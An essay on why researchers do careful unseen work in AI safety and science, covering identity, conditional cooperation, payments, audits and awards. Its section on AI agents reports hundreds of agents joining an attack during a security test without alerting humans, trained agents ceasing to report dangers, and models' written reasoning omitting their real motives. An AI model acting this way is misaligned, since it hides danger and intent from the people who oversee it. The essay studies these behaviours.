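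The growth in safety papers has a similar weakness as a measure. The classifier sorted papers by their titles and abstracts, and the boundary between safety and neighbouring topics such as reliability is vague. Some of the increase could come from researchers describing the same work differently now that safety is fashionable.

### The letter and the resignations

In July 2026, hundreds of AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for a slowdown. Down To Earth mentions it alongside several resignations over safety, including Jacob Coxon's from Anthropic in September.

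A signature on a public letter is weak evidence of what the signer does when nobody is looking. Suppose half of a company's researchers do careful hidden work, and 60 per cent of them sign, compared with 40 per cent of the others. Learning that a researcher signed raises the chance that she does such work only from 50 to 60 per cent. A signature may also be weaker evidence in a laboratory where colleagues admire it than in one where it could harm her career.

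Although the letter doesn't show who runs extra tests, executives and governments can learn from its hundreds of signatures that many employees would accept a limit on speed that applied to everyone. Someone who works at full speed only because everyone else does might accept such a limit.

Resigning is stronger evidence of sincerity because it means giving up a job. But it also removes a worried researcher from the place where she could have raised doubts or checked results. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more, has said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk, according to SMARTmania. Outsiders can't easily judge whether someone in his position is right to stay, and a researcher who stayed mainly for the salary could give the same reason.

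### Does a strong safety identity keep outsiders away?

Some of the field's hidden effort probably comes from people who see themselves as members of a community trying to prevent a catastrophe. Transformer argues that this community has become too closed. Its members tend to live in the same few cities, depend on the same few funders, and often post their work on their own forums instead of submitting it to journals. One of those forums admits people only after existing members trust them, even if they work on the subject professionally. An independent researcher choosing a team said it was much easier to take people he already knew.

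Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard who is outside the community, compared academics' suspicion of it to how they would view somebody recruiting for a religion. In identity models, people are worse off when they act like members of a group they don't belong to. A machine-learning researcher who associates safety work with that community might therefore avoid the work, even if she thinks the problem is real.

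Judging by the publication figures, this does not seem to keep many people away from the subject. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a known link to a safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of the 954 that could be checked in 2026. The count misses some links and leaves out work on forums, where insiders publish a lot. Even so, most of the growth in conference papers seems to come from people outside the established community.

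The charge is more convincing as a warning about whose criticism insiders hear. Transformer cites researchers who compare studies of "scheming" (AI systems secretly pursuing their own goals) with research on ape language 50 years ago. They fear that a small, close-knit group of authors who expect dangerous behaviour will read too much into ambiguous results.

A tight community has advantages for hidden work, since its members can often tell who is careful. But a member who wants only to be someone who takes AI risk seriously may be satisfied once she has found an alarming result. Wanting to be a careful researcher would give her a reason to recheck it.

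### When the researchers are AI agents

AI agents now do some research, often in large groups. Zarov and colleagues mention that OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents at once to produce its proof for the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Agents can also cooperate in ways that nobody wants. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and none of them alerted a human.

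Zarov and colleagues had their agents play a public goods game at different stages of training. The training rewarded whole teams for their results, without trying to work out what each agent contributed.

| Stage of training | Share contributed without punishment |
|---|---|
| Step 50 | about 50% |
| Step 100 | 81% |
| Step 150 | 31% |
| Steps 186 to 200 | 50–53% |

When agents could punish one another, they contributed 94 to 97 per cent throughout. Without punishment, they started generously even late in training, but in 71 per cent of runs from step 150 onwards nobody gave anything in the last round.

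In a second game, each agent could take a small guaranteed payoff or try for a larger one that required six of the eight agents to cooperate. The share that tried for the larger payoff fell from 98 to 56 per cent over training. The agents' written reasoning increasingly expressed worry that too few others would join, as a pessimistic conditional cooperator's might, but it did not become more selfish.

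During the same training, the share of ordinary team tasks that included a review of a teammate's work rose from 40 to 67 per cent. Reviewing could improve the team's score, but reporting a danger to an outsider could not. This resembles the pattern in the multitask model. Zarov and colleagues suggest that the lack of reward may explain the decline in reporting, but their experiments don't isolate the cause.

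Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, studied why AI agents cooperate. In their simulation, agents earned credits to pay for their own running, and chose between options that gave different amounts to themselves and to another agent. GLM 5.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave up more for others when future partners would learn of their choices, which suggests a concern for reputation. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 usually valued another agent's credits as highly as its own, whether or not anyone would find out.

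How the researchers described the other agent also mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown to give 10,000 credits to an agent described as its "continuation", but almost never did so for a "fork", although the descriptions were otherwise identical. Perrault and Wilder interpret this as a sign that the model's concern for another agent depends on how close it considers that agent to be to itself. But they warn that small changes in how a task is framed can greatly change what current models do, so the results may not predict behaviour elsewhere. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. In the basic version, GLM 5.3 mentioned that the situation might be artificial in 19 per cent of its responses.

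These experiments reveal little about human researchers. The agents in Zarov and colleagues' teams were copies of a single model, they had no careers, and further training could change their behaviour within days. The experiments matter more to laboratories that use agents for safety work, because an agent trained only on its team's score may stop doing checks that don't improve it.

With agents, unlike with people, laboratories can keep a full record of what was done, including whether the extra tests were run. The record of an agent's reasons is less reliable, since Perrault and Wilder found that the models' reasoning often left out the motive that seemed to explain a choice. Someone also has to read these records closely, and colleagues may find it as hard to check that this was done as to check that a referee read a paper's appendix.

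## What keeps identity-based motives alive, and what weakens them?

Retraining can change an AI agent's behavior within days, but scientists' ideas of what careful work requires usually change over years. Those ideas depend on who enters the field, whose habits they copy, what they believe about their colleagues, and how employers and journals treat them.

### Who joins, and for how much pay

A field can get careful researchers by attracting people who already care about its work. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, Besley and Ghatak (2005) study organisations that pursue a mission instead of profit, such as public bureaucracies and non-profits, where many staff believe in the mission. When employers and workers want the same thing, the organisation works better and has less need for strong financial incentives.

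A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose a project's chance of success equals the worker's effort *e*, which costs her *e*²/2. Success is worth 1 to the employer and gives the worker satisfaction worth *θ*, plus any bonus *b*. She chooses an effort of *b* + *θ*, and the employer's best bonus is (1 − *θ*)/2.

| Worker's satisfaction from success (*θ*) | Bonus offered | Effort | Average bonus earned |
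|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The more a worker cares about a project, the harder she works and the less her employer pays her. If nobody can see whether the project succeeded, the employer can't offer a bonus. Her effort then equals *θ*, the measure of how much she cares, so hiring someone with a high *θ* is the only way to get the work done. Besley and Ghatak warn that matching workers to organisations whose mission they share can also make an organisation conservative. For example, people who joined because they loved one way of checking results may resist a better one.

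Some scientists give up pay for the kind of work they want. For *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern collected job offers made to biologists finishing their first postdoctoral position. The sample was 164 offers to 66 people, each of whom had more than one, according to *Scientific workforce* (Williams, 2015), lecture slides that explain the study. Stern recorded whether each employer let its researchers publish, how strongly it encouraged them to, and whether they could continue their own projects.

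Stern needed several offers per person because more able scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Suppose an able biologist has two offers of $100,000 that allow publication and one of $110,000 that doesn't. A less able one has one offer of $60,000 that allows publication and two of $70,000 that don't. Both would give up $10,000 for the freedom to publish, yet the offers that allow it are about $3,000 higher on average. When Stern compared offers made to the same person, the jobs with more scientific freedom paid less, by about 25 per cent in the 1999 version of his study.

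This is good evidence that the biologists valued something about scientific jobs, although 66 people is a small sample. It is much weaker evidence about hidden work. Stern's "taste for science" includes a taste for recognition, and Williams notes that the preference may also reflect career concerns, since papers published now can lead to better offers later. A biologist who accepts a lower salary to publish may still not want to spend a week rechecking her results when no one will record that she did.

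### Careful laboratories that leave few successors

Competition within the field can undo the effects of good recruitment. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, argue that competition can spread poor methods even if no scientist cheats or consciously lowers her standards. Some research methods lead to more publications than others, and students learn methods from their supervisors. If universities hire people mainly for their publications, the methods that produce the most papers will spread. The pressure appears to be growing. Newly hired evolutionary biologists at the French research agency CNRS had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013.

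Their main example is statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect that really exists. Suppose that one hypothesis in ten is true, that when no effect exists a test still finds one 5 per cent of the time, and that journals publish only positive results. Two laboratories can each recruit 400 participants a year. The careful one runs four large studies, and the hasty one runs 20 small ones.

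| | Careful laboratory | Hasty laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in each study | 100 | 20 |
| Chance of detecting a real effect | 80% | 20% |
| Publications a year, on average | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Share of those publications that are wrong | 36% | 69% |

If laboratories produce successors in proportion to their publications, and the successors keep the same methods, the share of hasty laboratories will grow from one in ten to more than eight in ten within four generations. This can happen even if every scientist sincerely believes in what she was taught.

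In Smaldino and McElreath's computer simulations, selection for high output likewise leads to worse methods and more false findings. Having laboratories replicate one another's work slows the decline but doesn't stop it. They reviewed studies of statistical power in the behavioural sciences over about 60 years and found no improvement, despite repeated and widely cited calls for it. They call this evidence persuasive but not conclusive, since other pressures could also have kept power low.

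How fast care disappears depends on the field. If half of all hypotheses were true, perhaps because the field had better theories, the hasty laboratory would have a much smaller advantage, publishing 2.5 results a year to the careful one's 1.7.

Selection may lower the standard people associate with being a careful researcher without weakening their wish to be one. A student trained in the hasty laboratory can take pride in running her 20 small studies as her supervisor taught her. In Akerlof and Kranton's terms, her self-image doesn't suffer because her work meets the lowered ideal. According to *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture* (2024), Sacco and colleagues found that researchers were more willing to use questionable practices when they thought their profession considered those practices appropriate.

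### What researchers believe about one another

In theory, a researcher with a fixed ideal does the same work whatever her colleagues do. But she learns the ideal partly from them, and in the experiments many people gave more only when they expected others to. When work is hidden, researchers who follow an ideal and those who respond to what they expect of others both have to rely on beliefs they can't easily check.

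Those beliefs may be gloomy. For *Normative dissonance in science* (2007), Melissa Anderson, Brian Martinson and Raymond De Vries surveyed early- and mid-career scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. They compared support for traditional norms, such as sharing findings, and for "counternorms", such as keeping findings secret. The widest gap was between scientists' own ideals and how they thought other scientists typically behaved. On average, respondents thought that others followed the counternorms more than the norms. Behaviour seemed worse in fields that respondents described as competitive.

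*The Perverse Effects of Competition on Scientists' Work and Relationships* (Anderson, Ronning and colleagues, 2007) reports similar complaints from focus groups with 51 scientists, who blamed competition for strategic game-playing and less open sharing.

The survey doesn't show that the respondents were right about their colleagues. It compares respondents' ideals with their colleagues' behaviour, and nearly anyone's behaviour falls short of an ideal. Scientists also hear about a colleague's misconduct more often than about an appendix she read carefully. But respondents may have exaggerated their own devotion to the norms. Either way, a conditional cooperator who believes most of her colleagues cut corners has a reason to do so too.

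Suspicion can also make researchers withhold help. Lab Manager's *Fear of Being Exploited Is Stagnating Our Progress in Science*, a press release, describes studies of scientists in Europe and North America by psychologists in Munich and Marburg. Scientists with a strong latent fear of being exploited were more inclined to hide knowledge from colleagues. In one study, the psychologists reminded participants that they were researchers, hoping that this common identity might encourage them to share. The reminder instead made them more suspicious and more willing to hide what they knew. The psychologists suggest that this is because people think of a typical researcher as ambitious and cold.

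Similar results have replicated badly, so one surprising result from a brief reminder should be treated with caution. The participants also had little intention of hiding knowledge overall, but the psychologists suspect that the scientists who volunteered were unusually cooperative. If the result holds up, strengthening people's identity as researchers would help only when they think of researchers as cooperative.

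### When the field doubles in size

Suppose in a field of 100 people, 40 always contribute, 40 contribute if they believe at least half of the field does, and 20 never do. Cooperation is stable at 80 per cent. Then 100 newcomers arrive who don't yet contribute, perhaps because nobody has shown them how.

| | Members | Contributors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the newcomers arrive | 100 | 80 | 80% |
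| Just after they arrive | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| After the conditional cooperators stop | 200 | 40 | 20% |

None of the original members has become more selfish. If all the newcomers then left, cooperation would recover only to 40 per cent, because the conditional cooperators would still see less than half of the field contributing. Somebody would have to persuade at least ten conditional cooperators to contribute again before the rest had a reason to.

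The field could have absorbed up to 60 newcomers at once, since 80 contributors would still be half of 160 members. It could also have taken all 100 in two groups. Suppose 50 arrive first, which lowers the share who contribute to 53 per cent, and the field spends a year training them. If they come to resemble the original members, with 20 who always contribute, 20 who contribute conditionally and 10 who never do, then 120 of 150 people contribute. The next 50 lower the share only to 60 per cent, and after another year of training it returns to 80. How fast a field grows may therefore matter more than how large it becomes, which would be a problem for fast-growing conferences like ICLR.

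The example assumes that everyone knows the true share of contributors. When work is hidden, conditional cooperators may not notice that the newcomers contribute nothing, so 80 people keep working. But if the conditional cooperators had wrongly believed, before the newcomers arrived, that only 45 per cent contributed, they would have stopped. The share would then have fallen to 40 per cent, which would have seemed to confirm their belief.

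Even unbiased impressions can reduce cooperation when the true share of contributors is near the threshold. Suppose only 33 newcomers join, so that 60 per cent of the field contributes, and each month every conditional cooperator judges the field by five colleagues chosen at random. About a third of them will find fewer than three contributors among the five and stop contributing. The next month's samples will then include fewer contributors on average, and the share eventually settles at about 39 per cent. Without the newcomers, the same sampling errors would lower the share only from 80 to about 76 per cent.

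### Payment

Paying people to contribute when contributions fall can backfire, for a reason Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole explained in 2006. People judge one another, and themselves, by what they do, and a payment makes it harder to tell whether someone acted out of concern or for the money.

The caring researcher in the self-signalling example was 0.15 better off giving the day because it proved that she cared, which was worth 0.6 to her. Suppose a small payment, worth 0.05 to her, attracts people who want the money, so that only 60 per cent of contributors now care about the work. If she can't later recall her reasons, giving the day then makes her only 60 per cent sure that she cares, and she loses 0.24 of the 0.6. Even with the payment, she is now 0.04 worse off giving the day. A payment above 0.09 would make up for the loss if the mix of contributors stayed the same, but a larger payment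 would probably attract more people who want the money.

Two experiments that Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000 fit this account. *In-Group Identification on Motivation Crowding*, an undergraduate thesis by Vaidyanatha (2018), summarises both. In one, people paid ten cents for each correct answer on an intelligence test did worse than unpaid people, though larger payments improved performance again. In the other, volunteers collecting door to door for charity raised less when they could keep 1 or 10 per cent of the money than when they could keep nothing.

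Vaidyanatha looked for the same effect in a group he belonged to, which held video-game tournaments on California's Central Coast. The tournaments ran faster when players brought their own consoles, but bringing a console was a nuisance and risked damaging it. The organisers refunded anyone who brought one between $0 and $5 of the entry fee, depending on the event. Vaidyanatha's table lists 15 events, grouped here by the size of the refund.

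| Refund | Events | Entrants | Consoles per 100 entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 122 | 30 |
| $0.50 or $1 | 3 | 51 | 37 |
| $2 | 4 | 149 | 31 |
| $3 | 3 | 92 | 35 |
| $5 | 1 | 47 | 34 |

The published version of *In-group identification and motivation crowding* (Charness and Vaidyanatha, 2020) found no sign that small refunds discouraged people from contributing. If anything, people contributed at a lower rate without a refund. The study could still have missed a moderate effect, because only 51 entrants received the smallest refunds and the events differed in other ways.

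In a survey of 63 players, those who identified strongly with the community were 27 percentage points more likely to have brought a console. Vaidyanatha thinks these players probably explain why refunds didn't reduce contributions. But these players were also more interested in the game, and bringing a console may have made people feel that they belonged. Everyone could also see who had brought one, so the result may not apply to work that others can't see.

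Both the tournaments and the experiment that paid referees for speed suggest that modest payments are fairly safe, at least for work that others can see.

### Control and awards

Control can convey distrust. In an experiment that Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld published in 2006, a giver had 120 points and could transfer some of them to a receiver, who got double the amount. Before the transfer, the receiver could require a small minimum or leave the choice free. Most givers transferred less when the receiver imposed a minimum, and receivers who imposed a low one earned less on average than those who left the choice free. The reaction was much weaker when the rules of the experiment set the minimum, so givers seem to have resented the receiver's decision more than the limit itself.

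In 2012, Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the main parts of the experiment with 476 people. They confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these were usually too small to cancel its benefits.

A rule that achieves little can do more harm than good even if it weakens motivation only slightly. Suppose 80 referees spend eight hours on each report and 20 spend none, and a journal starts requiring evidence of at least two hours' work. The 20 who did nothing now contribute 40 hours in total. If the other 80 resent the rule and each cut back by more than half an hour, the journal loses more hours than it gains.

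Awards may do less harm, because they express thanks instead of distrust. Jana Gallus (2017) tested awards at the German-language Wikipedia, whose editors work unpaid and mostly under pseudonyms. She gave purely symbolic awards to a random selection of promising new editors. The awards raised the share who were still active the following month by about a fifth, and some of the effect lasted a year. Because the awards had no career value, Gallus suggests they may have made newcomers identify more with the community, though a taste for status could also explain the result.

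Contributors can stay active without working carefully. *Public Good Superstars* (Hergueux, Algan and colleagues, 2024) had 730 Wikipedia editors play a public goods game in 2011 and then followed their editing for nearly nine years. It classed editors as "superstars" if other editors had given them Barnstars, which are informal awards. It measured concern for social image by having people rate how much each editor's personal page seemed designed to impress, and by noting which superstars displayed their awards.

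Editors who cared more about their image contributed much more, but their work was of lower quality on average. Among casual editors, conditional cooperators also contributed more, though this link was far weaker than the one with image. Among superstars, only concern for image predicted how much they wrote. Editors who contributed more and treated others more cooperatively received more awards, but the number of awards was unrelated to the quality of their edits.

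Hergueux and colleagues think that image-conscious editors neglect quality because other editors can't easily see it. The study can't rule out that such people are simply worse editors, since it didn't randomly assign concern for image. But the multitask model predicts this pattern, with recognition in place of pay. A journal that gave awards to its most active referees would risk the same problem. Gallus's result suggests that it would be safer to use awards to welcome newcomers who have made a good start.

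### Practical measures and what they cost

Light spot checks could support both trust and care. In the theory of random auditing, rare checks can deter free riding, but a field might value them more because they help honest people see that others are honest too. In Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, people minded a limit less when no one had chosen to impose it. Selecting people for checks by a lottery that includes both professors and students should therefore cause less offence than having an editor pick out suspects.

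The main drawback of audits is the time they take. Suppose the field audits five of its 100 researchers each month, and each audit takes a day of a colleague's time, worth 1 unit. A day of careful work is worth 5 units to the field and takes 1 unit of the researcher's time, so the audits are worthwhile if they persuade two more people to contribute. If they also offend one volunteer enough to stop contributing, they need to persuade three.

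The same audits can estimate the overall share of careful reports. If auditors examine 50 randomly chosen reports and find that 40 are careful, the true share is probably between about 70 and 90 per cent. Publishing that figure without names would correct the pessimism of a conditional cooperator who guessed 45 per cent. But if the true share is 40 per cent and most people imagine it is 80, publishing it would lead conditional cooperators to stop contributing. Hiding bad figures would not work for long, because researchers would soon learn to read silence as bad news. A field with a low share might do better to recruit and train contributors before it starts publishing figures.

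When nobody can measure the total, contributors can still say that they contribute. In *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes an online appeal he ran for a non-profit. Critics immediately explained on its mailing lists why they would not donate. Other people donated, and some sent him enthusiastic private messages, but none of them told the lists. The next day, donors saw only arguments against donating, so each seemed to be alone. By contrast, members of his childhood synagogue called out their pledges from their seats, and people with objections raised them at another time.

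Yudkowsky blames a culture in which clever people are comfortable disagreeing in public but embarrassed to agree. He also warns that in a group that welcomes only agreement, members hide their doubts, each assumes everyone else is convinced, and those who remain sceptical leave. He therefore wants people to be able to voice both support and criticism. His story is a single anecdote and doesn't show that public pledges would have raised more money.

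Nobody can count the hours a referee spends on an appendix, so people who never contribute can claim that they do. A detailed account of the work is harder to fake. A professor who tells her students how she spent Saturday on a derivation, and where she found the mistake, also teaches them what careful refereeing involves. But she has to protect the author's confidentiality, and she may start to enjoy telling the story more than doing the work.

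Small groups make such conversations easier. In a laboratory of eight, a newcomer can watch somebody recheck a result and have her own work rechecked. But as earlier sections explained, small groups have little reason to make members do work that mainly benefits outsiders, and their standards can be low. Exchanging students between laboratories for a few months could expose them to different standards, though it would set everyone's projects back somewhat.

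Communities can also agree on what kind of people they want their members to be. *Doing good together*, a guide by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, recommends that effective altruists be unusually helpful, honest, friendly and willing to compromise. Part of its case comes from tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which computer programs played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. The most successful program began by cooperating and then copied its opponent's previous move.

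That program could see every move its opponent made, but a researcher can't see everything her colleagues do. The guide's argument about shared aims is more useful for hidden work. If two people want the same result, one can help the other without expecting anything in return, because the other's success is also her own. They don't need to monitor each other or bargain, but only if each trusts that the other really shares the aim. A member who breaks that trust also harms people she never dealt with, because everyone becomes warier. According to the guide, there has been little research on these questions.

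Norms about character are also vague enough to misuse. A senior researcher can call a critic unfriendly or a whistleblower disloyal. A field that wants careful members would need to say explicitly that good members are honest about errors, including other people's.

### Does this exploit the people who care?

All these measures depend on some people doing more than their share. In the simplified version of Besley and Ghatak's model, the worker who cares most works hardest and earns the smallest bonus. In the original field of 100, where 80 contribute, each contributor ends up with 3 and each free rider with 4. One day a month over thirty years adds up to 360 days, or about a year and a half of full-time work that a rival could have spent on papers.

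Committed people's willingness to contribute doesn't make it fair to leave the work to them, especially if the field trained them to feel guilty about refusing. That holds even if, as a defender could reply, nobody forces them to contribute and they would feel worse if they stopped. They are also 3 units better off than they would be if nobody contributed, and would be worse off only if fewer than 20 people gave the day.

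80,000 Hours cites the psychologist Adam Grant, who found that "givers", people who help without counting what they get back, were among the most successful members of many organisations. Other givers did badly, partly because "takers" exploited them. 80,000 Hours concludes that people should be generous but withhold help from anyone who repeatedly fails to cooperate. A postdoc can follow this advice with the colleagues whose mistakes she catches, but a referee can't, because she doesn't know which authors are careless referees themselves. Skimming their papers in revenge would also mostly harm readers.

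The field can instead reduce what contributors give up. Suppose a university gives researchers half a unit of relief from teaching each month for taking on shared work. It can't tell who does the work well, so all 100 researchers claim the relief. Of the 50 units given out, 40 go to the 80 people who give the day and 10 to the 20 who don't. Like any bonus that goes to everyone, the relief makes contributing easier without making it a better choice than not contributing.

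To narrow the gap between contributors and free riders, universities would have to give less credit for the extra papers that free riders write in the time they save. If hiring committees read three papers from each candidate instead of counting them all, an extra hasty paper would add little to a free rider's chances. Careful researchers would then lose fewer jobs to free riders, and more of them would stay in the field to train students. But the committees would have to spend longer reading, and outsiders could not easily tell how carefully they read.
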